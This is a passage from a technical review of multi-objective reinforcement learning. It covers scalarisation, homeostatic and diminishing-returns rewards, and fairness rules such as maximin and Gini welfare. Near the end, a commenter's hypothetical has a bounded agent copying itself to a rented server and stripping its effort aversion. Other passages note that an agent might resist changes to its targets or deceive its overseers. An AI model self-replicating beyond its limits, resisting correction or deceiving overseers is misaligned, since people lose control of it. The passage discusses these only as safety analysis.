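Since non-linear goals cause so much trouble, a designer might hope to replace one with a single reward that has the same effect. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines when this is possible. A Markovian reward depends only on the agent's current situation and action, as most rewards in reinforcement learning do. Skalse and Abate say that such a reward expresses a goal if it ranks all policies in the same order as the goal does.

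They prove that a goal defined on several average returns passes this test only if it amounts to a weighted sum. Four other goals therefore fail it, except in trivial cases: putting the objectives in strict order of priority, raising the worst-served objective, meeting as many thresholds as possible, and maximising one objective once another has reached a threshold.

A coin toss shows why no single reward can express the goal of maximizing the lowest average return across objectives. Suppose the agent makes one choice at the start, between returns of (10, 0) and (0, 10) on two objectives. Either choice has a lowest return of 0, but a fair coin toss between them has a lowest average return of 5, so the coin toss is better under this goal. Under any single reward, though, the coin toss earns the average of what the two choices earn, which can't be higher than both.

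A cautious designer might prefer a guaranteed return of 5 in an episode to an even chance of 11 or nothing, even though the gamble averages 5.5. Designers usually express this caution by applying a concave utility function to the return. In a second theorem, Skalse and Abate prove that no other Markovian reward can reproduce the effect of this function over all possible histories if the discount factor is at least 0.5, as it almost always is in practice.

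This need not contradict the statement by Silver and colleagues that one reward can represent risk-averse utilities, because their definition lets a reward depend on everything that has happened so far. A designer could keep a running total for each objective, show the totals to the agent, and give *u*(*G*) as one reward at the end of the episode. That would express the goal with a single number, but the agent would get no feedback until then.

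Skalse and Abate's test is also strict, because it requires the reward to rank all policies correctly. If a designer only needs the right policy to come first, some Markovian reward will put it first, provided the policy always takes the same action in the same situation. The designer could reward those actions, but would need to know the right policy already. Skalse and Abate chose the stricter test because training in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy, so the ranking of imperfect policies matters too.

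### Objectives that discount the future differently

Even a plain sum can fail if the objectives discount the future at different rates. Pitis gives the example of an agent that chooses each day between work and play. A day of play earns 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, so future play quickly loses its appeal. A day of work earns 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9, so future work counts for almost as much as work today. Adding the two discounted returns gives these values:

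| Plan | Value on the first day |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play for one day, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent chooses to play today and start working tomorrow. The next day it faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it plays and postpones work again. It ends up never working, which is the worst plan in the table. This happens even though the work reward is accurate, has the same weight as the play reward and provides most of the value of every good plan.

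Pitis adds consistency over time to Harsanyi's assumptions, meaning that the agent's preferences today about tomorrow must match the preferences it will have tomorrow. Pitis then proves that no fixed combination of Markovian rewards satisfies all the assumptions if the objectives can have different discount factors. If the discount factors are equal, a weighted sum satisfies the assumptions, and Pitis regards this as a justification for using one.

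The proposed repair multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor after every step, so the agent needs to store only one extra number per objective. After a day of play, the weight on play is 0.5 and the weight on work is 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70. Playing for one more day first is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the agent now goes to work.

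However, the repair keeps shrinking the weight on play relative to the weight on work. After ten days, the ratio is about 0.3% of its original value. Play has become a minority objective because the agent is still following its preferences from the first day. Pitis suggests letting the agent gradually forget its old preferences, which gives up a little consistency so that later preferences also count.

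### Plain sums in multi-task learning

The strongest experimental evidence for adding objectives together comes from multi-task learning, in which one neural network learns several tasks at once. The network is usually trained to minimise the sum of the tasks' losses, which measure its errors. Some researchers worried that the tasks would pull the network in conflicting directions, so they designed optimisers that examine each task's pull separately before every update.

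Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, compared several of these optimisers with plain summing. Across three sets of image tasks and a set of simulated robot tasks called Meta-World, no special optimiser consistently beat the plain sum. This held even for a set of street scenes in which one task's loss was about ten times smaller than another's. The special optimisers were also slower. On a set of 40 image-labelling tasks, one of them took roughly 35 times as long as plain summing. On 50 robot tasks, plain summing took about 15 hours, while three of the special optimisers took more than a week.

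These results are a reason to hesitate before replacing a plain sum with something more complicated. But Kurin and colleagues supplemented the sum with standard techniques to prevent overfitting, and in the robot tests they also put the rewards on a common scale. They blame an earlier poor result on the lack of such scaling. They mostly report the average accuracy or success rate across tasks, which could hide very poor performance on one task. For the street scenes they report each task separately, but they may have taken each measure from a different stage of training. The results therefore do not show that one network did well on every task at the same time.

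In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) analyze mathematically whether every Pareto-optimal result can be reached with some set of weights. For the simple linear networks they study, the answer depends on the width of the layer that the tasks share. If that layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, the network can do its best on all of them at once, and any positive weights will work. If it has fewer, the tasks compete for capacity, and in general weighted sums cannot reach some of the balanced results.

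Hu and colleagues tested weighted sums on three prediction tasks from a robot-arm dataset, using networks whose shared layer was only one unit wide. They trained 100,000 models, each with a random weighting of the tasks, and the models tended to do well on one or two tasks at the expense of the rest. Two specialised optimisers found balanced results that none of the weighted sums had reached. They show that choosing randomly between two networks would also remove the dents in this range of achievable trade-offs, although each prediction would still come from one network or the other.

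Their proofs cover only linear networks with very narrow or almost wide enough shared layers, and they say they do not mean to refute the experiments in favour of summing. The two sets of findings are compatible. In a test without the extra techniques against overfitting, Kurin and colleagues found that plain summing quickly drove every task's training loss towards its minimum, as expected of a network with spare capacity. A larger network can remove conflicts over capacity but not conflicts that come from the environment, such as an agent having only 400 steps in which to find food, water and gold.

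### Is a non-linear rule still one objective?

A sceptic might say that the debate is only about words, because multi-objective learning is ordinary learning with a more elaborate objective. On this view, an agent that applies a rule *S* to a list of values *V* maximises *S*(*V*), which is a single number however complicated *S* is.

This correctly describes how the agent chooses, and the definition of scalarisation used here covers non-linear rules as well as weighted sums. But the designer still has to decide which rule to use and whether to apply it to steps, episodes or averages, and the coin toss shows how much those decisions can matter. The sceptic can also accept that keeping the list lets people inspect *V*, and lets them change *S* while the agent is running.

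Users can change the weights of Friedman and Fontaine's particle-pushing agent without retraining it. In a 2023 summary of their reply, Vamplew and colleagues propose building oversight around this flexibility. The agent would learn good policies for many utility functions and follow one of them, and an overseer would regularly review the results and revise the choice of policy. In the original reply, they imagine a parrot that gets loose in an automated factory. The control system recognises an animal but has never had to weigh an animal's safety against damaged products. With separate estimates for each objective, it could detect that the trade-off is unfamiliar and ask a person what to do, or shut down safely if nobody answers. They concede that a superintelligent agent might deceive its overseers or reason in ways that people cannot follow.

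Both advantages depend on keeping the list of separate rewards, whatever rule the agent uses to choose. A designer can let a robot act on a weighted sum and still have it record every reward and learn a separate value for each, though this takes some extra computation. A robot trained on a non-linear score offers neither advantage if it discards the separate rewards.

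## Why biology and economics are cited in favour of balance

A designer who keeps the rewards separate still has to decide how much an extra unit of each should count. Researchers who favour balance often look to biology and economics for guidance. An animal needs a certain amount of water, and much more or much less harms it. People usually value the tenth unit of a good less than the first. Both observations support transforming the raw amounts before adding them, so that success on one objective cannot endlessly make up for failure on another.

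### Needs with a target

Living things keep their temperature, water, blood sugar and other internal quantities within narrow bounds, a process called homeostasis. If we plot how well an animal is doing against the water in its body, the curve is an upside-down U, with its peak at the right amount and a fall on either side. Pihlakas (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, suggests a simple formula for an agent with several needs of this kind:

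reward = −*w*₁(target₁ − actual₁)² − *w*₂(target₂ − actual₂)² − …

Each need has its own weight *w*, and the agent loses more the further it strays from a target in either direction. With targets of 10 for food and water and both weights set to 1, the formula and a plain sum rate four conditions as follows:

| Food | Water | Plain sum | Squared-deviation reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
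| 7 | 7 | 14 | −18 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | −100 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 | −200 |

The plain sum gives the same score to the healthy agent in the first row and the overfed, dehydrated one in the last row. Under the squared formula, food can contribute at most zero, so no amount of eating makes up for a lack of water. Eating twice the target lowers the score further.

Squaring also steers the agent towards its most urgent need. If a reading is *d* units short, one more unit improves the reward by *d*² − (*d* − 1)² = 2*d* − 1. An agent that is six units short of water and two short of food therefore gains 11 from one unit of water and 3 from one unit of food.

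The formula still permits some sacrifices. Being five units short of both food and water gives a penalty of 50, while being seven short of water and not short of food gives 49, so the agent would accept worse thirst to end its hunger. Because the formula is still a sum, with penalties in place of raw amounts, it is compatible with Harsanyi's theorem, provided that the penalties measure how bad each shortage is.

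An unlimited reward such as gold can still lead the agent to miss its targets, but squaring the shortages limits how far it will go, whereas a weighted sum sets no limit. Suppose the agent gets 9 points of gold for each unit it lets its water fall below the target. The penalty is 1 point for the first missing unit, 3 for the second and 9 for the fifth, so the agent gains nothing by going beyond a shortage of four. The scale of the rewards still matters, because with 99 points of gold per unit the agent would stop only at a shortage of 49, which might be fatal.

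### How an animal's needs could produce its rewards

Reinforcement learning theory usually takes rewards as given, which leaves open why water should be rewarding to an animal at all. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, propose that an outcome is rewarding to the extent that it brings the body closer to its targets. They call the body's overall distance from its targets the drive. If *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on are the sizes of the gaps between each reading and its target, the drive is

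*D* = (*d*₁^*n* + *d*₂^*n* + …)^(1/*m*),

and the reward for an outcome is the drive before it minus the drive after it. The numbers *m* and *n* set the shape of the function. When both are 2, as Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) note in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, the drive is the ordinary straight-line distance from the target.

Keramati and Gutkin get the most lifelike behaviour when *n* is greater than *m* and both exceed 1. With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, an agent that is three units short of food, and otherwise in balance, has a drive of 9. One unit of food cuts the drive to 4, for a reward of 5. If the agent had been five units short, the same meal would have earned 25 − 16 = 9, so food is more rewarding to a hungrier agent. If it had been full, the meal would have earned −1.

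Thirst also changes the value of the meal. When the agent is three units short of food and five short of water, a unit of food earns about 1.3 and a unit of water earns 8.2. Keramati and Gutkin cite animal experiments with the same pattern. For example, rats work harder for food when they are hungrier, and a lack of calcium reduces an animal's appetite for phosphorus.

Agents in the model also avoid risk. In one simulation, an agent could spend time in either of two compartments that supplied the same average amount of energy, one steadily and the other erratically. It learned to prefer the steady one because the model penalises a rare large shortage more than frequent small ones.

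Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that maximises these rewards also keeps its body as close to its targets as possible, as long as it discounts the future. The algebra is short. With a discount factor γ below 1, and writing *D*₀ for the starting drive and *D*₁, *D*₂ and so on for the drive after each step, the return over an endless run is

*D*₀ − (1 − γ)(*D*₁ + γ*D*₂ + γ²*D*₃ + …).

The agent cannot change the starting drive, *D*₀, so it can raise its return only by reducing the later drives. Without discounting, the gains and losses along the way cancel out, and the total reward over any period is the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. A day of dangerous thirst would then earn the same return as a comfortable day if both began and ended with the same drive. A designer who rewards improvements therefore has to check the discount factor as well as the targets.

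An agent of this kind may also let one reading get worse for a while. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of a fever, which moves body temperature away from its target but helps fight an infection. An imbalance at one moment is therefore not necessarily neglect.

### One learner for all needs, or one for each

An animal with several needs might learn about them all together or about each one separately. *Reward Bases*, which models how animals pursue several types of reward, cites studies in which models that learn a separate expected reward for each type describe primate and rodent behaviour well. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) tested whether separate learning would help an artificial agent.

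Their agent moved around a grid with a different resource concentrated in each of the four corners. It saw only the 3-by-3 area around it and four internal readings. Each reading started at 0.5 and had a target of 5. It fell by 0.004 with every step and rose when the agent stood on the matching resource. Staying in one corner would therefore satisfy one need while the other three got worse. The agent had to learn within a single run of 30,000 steps.

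Dulberg and colleagues compared two designs, each with about 1.09 million adjustable parameters. The first used one neural network, trained on the reduction in a drive that combined all four needs. The second used four smaller networks, each trained on the drive for one need. Each smaller network estimated how good every possible move would be for its need. The agent then added up the four estimates for each move and took the move with the highest total.

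The single learner needed a long initial period of mostly random moves to do well. Varying this period from one step to 10,000 made little difference to the agent with four learners. With a period of one step, that agent did as well as the best single learners or better. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that the four learners help one another explore, because a trip to satisfy thirst also takes the food learner to new places. The agent with four learners also settled at its targets sooner, while the single learner overshot them at first.

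Halfway through another set of runs, the researchers fixed the fourth reading at 20, a value the agents had never encountered. The agent with four learners kept meeting its other three needs, but the single-learner agent got worse at meeting them and did not clearly recover. A fuller study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), confirmed that agents with separate learners had advantages in exploration and in changing environments, and found that they coped well as the number of conflicting needs increased.

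These results support learning about objectives separately, but they don't show that target ranges work better than unlimited rewards, because both designs had targets. They also aren't evidence against combining objectives by adding, since the agent with four learners chose its moves by a plain sum.

The reward formula may also explain part of the single learner's trouble. Dulberg and colleagues used *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, and a reading stuck at 20 is 15 units from its target. If the formula still applied after the change, the single learner would have earned √(15⁴ + 1) − √(15⁴), or about 0.002, for closing a one-unit gap in another need. The separate learner for that need would still have earned 1. When an agent can't meet one need, the feature that makes thirst reduce the appeal of food can thus make the agent nearly indifferent to every need it can still meet.

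### Diminishing returns

Money and gold have no natural target, since more is nearly always useful. Economists usually describe such goods with a concave utility function, in which each further unit adds less value than the one before. Pihlakas argues that AI agents should treat unlimited objectives the same way.

In the earlier example of dividing ten units of effort, the agent maximising a plain sum put everything into A, where each unit earned 1.0, compared with 0.9 in B. If it instead maximises the sum of the square roots of the two rewards, it does best by spending about 5.3 units on A and 4.7 on B. Lowering the weight on A from 0.48 to 0.47 also has a smaller effect. It moved all ten units under a weighted sum of the rewards, but moves only about 0.2 of a unit when the square roots are weighted instead.

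Adding the square roots of the rewards can also select a compromise that no weighted sum of the rewards would. Of the policies worth (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10), the compromise (4, 4) scores highest, at 4, while the other two score about 3.2 each.

Economists draw the same idea as indifference curves. Each curve joins all the combinations of two goods that a person likes equally. For someone with diminishing returns on both goods, the curve bows towards the origin, because the less they have of one good, the more of the other they need to make up for losing another unit of the first.

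Perfect substitutes are at one extreme. An example is two brands of water that taste the same to the buyer, who will always swap one bottle for another, so the indifference curves are straight lines. Perfect complements, which are useful only together, are at the other extreme. Pihlakas gives the example of left and right shoes. Someone who has one pair gains almost nothing from an extra right shoe, because the number of usable pairs is the smaller of the two counts.

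| Good 1 | Good 2 | Perfect substitutes (sum) | Diminishing returns (sum of square roots) | Perfect complements (lower number) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 9 | 1 | 10 | 4.0 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 15 | 5.4 | 5 |

Adding rewards together makes the objectives perfect substitutes, because a loss on one can be offset by a gain on another at a fixed rate. Weights change only that rate. A designer who adds rewards for parcels delivered and injuries avoided has therefore assumed, probably without meaning to, that delivering enough parcels can make up for any injury.

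Economics does not imply that every pair of objectives needs balancing, however. If an agent collects gold and silver only to sell them at fixed market prices, the metals are perfect substitutes, and an agent that collects only the easier one neglects nothing. Whether balance matters depends on what the objectives are for. As general evidence that people prefer average results on everything to extremes on a few things, Pihlakas cites research on a scale that measures preference for moderation. But the existence of such a scale suggests that people differ in this preference, since it would otherwise be of little use to researchers.

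### Strong incentives for measured tasks

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a closely related problem, in which an employer pays a worker who divides effort among several tasks. They showed that if effort on one task makes effort on another harder for the worker, a stronger incentive for the first draws effort away from the second. For instance, a school that pays teachers for their pupils' test results may get better results but less teaching of what the tests don't measure.

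This can happen even if the test is accurate and the teachers are honest. If both kinds of teaching are equally tiring per hour but only one earns a bonus, a teacher who cares only about pay and rest will spend every working hour on the one that earns it. This is another corner solution, caused by wages rather than weights. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do best to pay a fixed wage, with no bonus even for the task that is easy to measure.

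Their diagnosis applies to an AI agent with a limited number of steps, since a step spent on one objective is unavailable for another. Their remedy is harder to apply. A fixed wage works because many teachers will do some of everything without a bonus, but a constant reward gives an agent trained from scratch no reason to prefer one action over another. A concave utility function is a partial substitute. With a square root, the hundredth point on a measured task adds only about 0.05, so the agent has less reason to pursue it at the expense of other objectives. However, the agent still has no reason to spend steps on an unrewarded objective.

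### Pihlakas's argument

Pihlakas combines these ideas to argue that safe agents should treat two kinds of objectives differently. Final needs, such as food, rest and company, should have target ranges because they are bounded, and too much is harmful even to the need itself. Instrumental goals, such as money or protection against future risks, are useful for other things and have no obvious upper limit, so they should have diminishing returns. In both cases, an agent that is already doing well on one objective gains little by pushing it further, so it does best to work on the one it has served worst.

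In a 2025 post, Pihlakas argues that this would make agents safer in several ways. An agent could stop once it had met all its targets, such as making 100 paperclips. Because little is at stake in any one objective, it would have little to gain from extreme measures. It should also be easier to redirect, because its designers would build it to expect that its targets may change.

The same reasoning applies to safety objectives, because without diminishing returns an agent might use unlimited resources to check that it had never caused any harm. Pihlakas would treat many safety objectives as soft constraints, which an agent may violate slightly, but with a penalty that increases as the violation grows. The post reports that workforce-planning algorithms built on these principles have worked well for 15 years. This is useful practical evidence, but a trained agent, unlike a planning program,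 may learn to pursue something other than the formula it is given.

The argument from diminishing returns to balance needs some qualification because switching between tasks takes time. For example, an agent might have 400 steps, collect one unit of food or water per step, and need four steps to walk between the two. It would end up with 40 units of each if it switched after every unit, but 160 of each if it collected 16 units before each switch. Both approaches produce perfect balance over the whole run, but keeping the amounts balanced at every moment cuts the total to a quarter. Pihlakas acknowledges this problem and leaves open how long an agent should stay with one task before switching.

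Some goals also cannot be half met. An agent with enough material for one bridge gains nothing by building two half-bridges. Pihlakas accepts that such cases require triage, in which the agent deliberately gives up one objective to achieve another.

### Building an unbounded helper

A commenter on the 2025 post argues that a moderate agent might create an immoderate one. In the example, an AI wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and is mildly averse to effort, so it won't build a fortress around the bin to be slightly more certain of the count. But it could rent a server, copy its own code, remove the aversion to effort, and let the copy work tirelessly to raise the probability from 99.99% to 99.9999%. The commenter adds that having other objectives wouldn't prevent this, because the agent could pursue them while the copy built the fortress.

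The example shows that a bounded goal can still leave an agent with endless small improvements to make. The agent can reach its target number of paperclips, but it can never be completely certain that it has done so or that the paperclips will stay there.

Pihlakas agrees that this could happen, but argues that using a helper would have drawbacks for the main agent. The main agent would be accountable for what the helper did, and the fortress might damage other things the main agent cares about. A well-designed helper would have several objectives of its own and would treat walls as an instrumental goal with diminishing returns. Pihlakas adds that whoever ordered the paperclips probably means to take them away, so the agent need not guard them forever. The post presents homeostasis as one of several properties that a safe agent needs.

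Whether the agent would build a helper depends largely on how much doing so would lower its score. If losing the paperclips would take 100 points from the agent, raising its confidence from 99.99% to 99.9999% is worth about 0.01 points. Even a slight loss elsewhere would outweigh that gain, but a capable agent may lose almost nothing by copying itself. The agent would also count the side effects as losses only if its designers had included the relevant objectives. A well-designed helper would be safe, but the commenter asked whether the agent would have any reason to build one.

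Pihlakas plans a test in which an agent can produce either well-behaved helpers or runaway optimisers and must learn to produce only the first kind. This would show whether an agent can learn to tell them apart, but it would be a weaker test of the commenter's scenario, in which the agent understands the difference and prefers the runaway helper because it serves the agent's goal better. Another commenter supports homeostatic design for agents with roughly human intelligence and speed that cannot make many copies of themselves. Helpers are less dangerous within those limits.

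### Wrong targets and tougher competitors

A target range protects an objective only if the designer sets it sensibly. Suppose an agent has a food target of 40, but its body uses up food so fast that its food level never rises above 12. The agent is always at least 28 units short, so each meal improves the squared-deviation reward by at least 55. If the agent has no water and a water target of 10, its first drink improves the reward by only 19, so it keeps eating until it dies of thirst. Pihlakas calls such an unreachable objective a "negative utility monster", because the agent can never finish pursuing it. A plain sum cannot fail in this particular way because it has no targets.

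Changing a target later may also be harder than the argument suggests. If an agent judges the future by its present water target of 10, it will expect a change to 20 to leave it with ten units too many, for a penalty of 100 points. It therefore has a limited reason to resist the change. Pihlakas says agents should accept new targets without resisting or manipulating people, but that researchers still have to work out the details and test them.

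Competition is another difficulty. *Can we just make it lazy?*, from the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that companies are unlikely to build "lazy" AI because customers want an AI that works hard on their requests. A homeostatic agent is not quite lazy in this sense, since it works hard whenever a reading is far from its target. But it stops when the reading reaches the target, and a rival that never stops may overtake it. If two agents start with equal resources, and one's grow by 10% a round and the other's by 5%, the first will have about four times as much after 30 rounds. Pihlakas notes that nobody would give resources to an agent so cautious that it never got anything done. The same commercial pressure could count against a merely moderate agent.

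Training may also fail to produce a moderate agent. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, from the same companion, predicts that penalising an AI for excessive effort would give it only a superficial habit, which might not survive further training for difficult tasks such as curing cancer. This prediction is about very capable systems and is based more on argument than experiment. But for any trained agent, a concave reward function describes what the designer rewards, which may differ from what the agent ends up pursuing.

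### How far animals are a precedent

Animals show that one body can manage many conflicting needs over a lifetime. But evolution favoured balance only where it helped animals to reproduce. Pacific salmon, for example, stop eating on their way upstream to spawn and die soon afterwards. Their homeostasis fails completely, but this makes sense as a way of passing on their genes.

An animal whose reward system favours balance can still fail to achieve it. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, an animal estimates from taste and smell how much a food will reduce its needs, and its reward depends on that estimate. This would explain why animals work for saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories. In the model, seeking reward is guaranteed to keep the body stable only if these estimates are accurate on average. An artificial agent with target ranges would be equally vulnerable to a faulty sensor or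 a misleading measure.

An animal's body also enforces limits that software lacks. A stomach can hold only so much, and an animal that ignores thirst for long enough dies. People have the same bodily limits, yet some pursue money or power far beyond any bodily need, so bounded needs do not limit everything an intelligent creature does. Pihlakas also concedes that people may build strongly optimising machines.

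Biology also sets an animal's targets, since a body temperature that kills is plainly wrong. Designers have no comparable guide to how much privacy or fairness is enough, or how much risk to bystanders is acceptable. They can take the shape of the curve from biology, but they have to decide where its peak should be.

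## Combining rules that protect the worst-served objective

A designer who wants to balance several objectives still has to choose a formula. Options include square roots and target ranges, as well as formulas from political philosophy, economics and engineering. The formulas differ in how much an agent may lose on its worst-served objective in exchange for gains on others, and in how sensitive they are to a change of units.

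This section tests the combining rules on three policies for the agent that collects food, drink and gold. As before, the balanced policy scores (6, 6, 6) and the gold-first policy scores (5, 0, 20). A new gold-leaning policy scores (5, 4, 15). All three are Pareto-optimal, and the gold-first policy has the highest plain sum, with 25 points against 24 for gold-leaning and 18 for balanced.

### The lowest score and the largest shortfall

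The maximin rule scores a policy by its worst result. If *V*₁ to *V*ₙ are the policy's returns on *n* objectives, the score is

min(*V*₁, *V*₂, …, *V*ₙ).

Maximin scores each policy by its lowest return, so the balanced policy wins with 6, against 4 for gold-leaning and 0 for gold-first. No amount of gold can make up for a lack of drink. But maximin also rates (4, 4) and (4, 400) as equally good. A variant called leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second-lowest returns, then the third-lowest, and so on, though it still ranks (5, 5) above (4.9, 1,000).

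The Chebyshev rule looks at how far each return falls short of an ideal. If *z*ᵢ is the best return that any policy achieves on objective *i*, and *w*ᵢ is a weight, the agent minimises

max of *w*ᵢ(*z*ᵢ − *V*ᵢ) over all objectives.

The ideal is (6, 6, 20). With equal weights, the balanced policy comes last because it is 14 coins short, while the gold-first policy is at most 6 units short on any objective. If the designer instead divides each shortfall by the ideal return, the gold-first policy comes last because it misses 100% of the available drink. The rule protects whichever objective has the largest shortfall in the chosen units, which may not be the one the designer was worried about.

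Both rules can select compromises that no weighted sum would, such as (4, 4) from among (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). The non-linear rule that Shah and Jeewa tried on the treasure-hunting submarine was a Chebyshev rule, and it did only slightly better than the weighted sum, so an agent may not learn a compromise even when the rule can select it.

### Safety first, up to a threshold

Sometimes one objective should outrank another. A lexicographic rule considers the second objective only to break a tie on the first. This is very strict, so designers often add a threshold. With a safety score *S*, a threshold *t* and a performance score *P*, the agent first maximises

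min(*S*, *t*)

and then, among the options that tie, maximises *P*. Safety beyond *t* earns nothing extra.

Suppose the agent puts food and drink ahead of gold, with a threshold of 5 for each. Only the balanced policy meets both thresholds, so the agent chooses it. If the designer lowers the thresholds to 4, the gold-leaning policy also meets them, and the agent chooses it because it yields more gold. The rule fully protects drink only up to the threshold, so the designer needs to know the right threshold in advance.

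In *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (2021), Vamplew, Foale and colleagues tested rules of this kind on agents that had to finish a task while disturbing their surroundings as little as possible. They found that non-linear rules work badly when an agent's estimates are noisy. For example, suppose two actions are perfectly safe, but the agent estimates the safety of one at 0 and of the other at −0.001. With a threshold of 0, it rejects the second action even if that action would score 20 points more on the task. In a weighted sum, an error of 0.001 would hardly matter.

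Later work found further problems with learned value estimates. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* reports that noisy estimates critically affected whether agents settled on a stable policy. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe two more, which they call value function interference and overestimation sensitivity. Interference can arise when a rule rates two very different results equally. For example, if an agent sometimes goes on to get (10, 0) and sometimes (0, 10), its stored estimate may drift towards (5, 5), a result it never gets. The agent may then pass up a (4, 4) that it could actually get. Convergence is still possible in principle, since Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*,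 prove that their family of algorithms reaches lexicographically optimal policies.

Another approach is to convert the priority back into a weighted sum. In *Safety embedding*, Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues propose training a simulated car with a lexicographic algorithm that keeps adjusting the weights on safety and progress. They then use the final weights as fixed weights in a single reward for other agents. An agent that receives only this reward cannot choose to ignore safety, whereas it could if it received the rewards separately.

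A single reward can rank the right policy first even though, as Skalse and Abate proved, it cannot reproduce the full lexicographic ranking. If breaking a vase can never gain a robot more than 100 parcels, any weight above 100 on vases makes a careful policy best. Other policies will still be ranked in the wrong order. The lexicographic ranking puts a safe but useless policy above a productive one that breaks a vase once in a million runs, whereas any fixed weight reverses this order once the risk is small enough. The chosen weight may also be too low in a new environment where breaking a vase gains the robot 500 parcels.

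### Nash welfare and the generalised Gini rule

Nash welfare, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the returns together instead of adding them. Taking the *n*th root keeps the result in familiar units:

(*V*₁ × *V*₂ × … × *V*ₙ)^(1/*n*).

The gold-first policy scores zero, however much gold it collects. Nash welfare also doesn't depend on the size of the units. If the designer measures drink in millilitres instead of litres, every policy's product grows a thousandfold and the ranking stays the same. The rule does depend on where zero is set. It gives (5, 0, 20) and (0, 0, 0) the same score, and it fails when returns are negative, because two negative returns multiply to a positive number.

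The generalised Gini welfare function gives the largest weight to the worst-served objective, whichever that happens to be. The agent sorts the returns from lowest to highest, writes them as *V*₍₁₎ to *V*₍ₙ₎, and maximises

*w*₁*V*₍₁₎ + *w*₂*V*₍₂₎ + … + *w*ₙ*V*₍ₙ₎, with *w*₁ > *w*₂ > … > *w*ₙ > 0.

In *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020) chose this function because it has three properties they require of fairness. A fair policy must be Pareto-optimal. Swapping the objectives' labels must make no difference. Moving some reward from a better-served objective to a worse-served one must count as an improvement if it narrows the gap between them. Setting *w*₁ to 1 and the other weights to 0 gives maximin, equal weights give the plain average, and weights that decrease extremely steeply give leximin.

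The table shows how the rules rank the three policies. The Gini weights are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7.

| Rule | Balanced (6, 6, 6) | Gold-leaning (5, 4, 15) | Gold-first (5, 0, 20) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 18 | 24 | 25 | Gold-first |
| Maximin | 6 | 4 | 0 | Balanced |
| Largest shortfall, in raw units | 14 | 5 | 6 | Gold-leaning |
| Largest shortfall, as a share of the ideal | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | Gold-leaning |
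| Nash welfare | 6.0 | 6.7 | 0 | Gold-leaning |
| Generalised Gini | 6.0 | 5.9 | 4.3 | Balanced |

The generalised Gini rule still allows neglect if the gain on another objective is large enough. While drink is lowest and gold highest, one unit of drink is worth four coins, so a gold-first policy that collected 33 coins instead of 20 would score higher than the balanced one, even though the agent never drinks. The rule also ignores the objectives' labels. This suits people with equal claims, but it means the designer can make drink matter more than gold only by changing the units.

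Siddique and colleagues tested the rule on three simulated tasks: managing sea otters and the abalone they eat, controlling the traffic lights where four roads meet, and sharing bandwidth among 16 computers. Each weight was half the one before it, so with 16 computers, the best-served one had 1/32,768 of the weight of the worst-served. This made the rule close to leximin. In all three tasks, agents trained on the Gini rule spread their rewards more evenly than agents trained on the plain average. In the wildlife task, the rarer species did better, but the total density of animals fell. In the traffic task, average waiting times rose, but not by much. The study compared the rule only with equal weights, so it doesn't show how fixed weights would have performed if they had been tuned.

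### Counting what the agent has already collected

A rule that favours the worst-served objective must take into account the reward each objective has received so far. In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) give the example, with Gini weights of 0.8 and 0.2, of an agent that has already earned (10, 0) and must choose between two final actions, worth (0, 10) and (5, 5).

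| Final action | Score for future rewards only | Total for the episode | Score for the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 10) | 2 | (10, 10) | 10 |
| (5, 5) | 5 | (15, 5) | 7 |

An agent that considers only future rewards chooses an action whose own rewards are balanced across the objectives, even if that leaves the episode's total rewards unbalanced. The remedy is to include the rewards collected so far in the agent's description of its situation.

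This memory matters more when there are more objectives. Suppose an agent has *n* steps and can serve one of *n* objectives at each. If it keeps track of which ones it has served, it can serve each one once, for a Nash welfare of 1. If it picks at random, it serves all of them with probability *n*!/*n*^*n*, and otherwise its Nash welfare is zero. This probability is 50% for two objectives, 3.8% for five and 0.04% for ten. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a similar example to show that the expected Nash welfare of policies without memory can shrink towards zero. The paper's learning algorithm adds past rewards to estimated future rewards for each objective before calculating the welfare.

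Siddique, Li and Cao extend the Gini rule to agents that learn many fair policies at once, for users with different preferences. They prove that if agents may choose at random, a policy that maximizes some weighted sum can always achieve the best Gini score. This can fail without randomness. Suppose the options are (4, 4), (10, 0) and (0, 10). Gini weights of 2/3 and 1/3 give (4, 4) a score of 4 and the other two 3.3, but no weighted sum selects (4, 4). With randomness, the agent can toss a coin between (10, 0) and (0, 10), which averages (5, 5) and scores 5.

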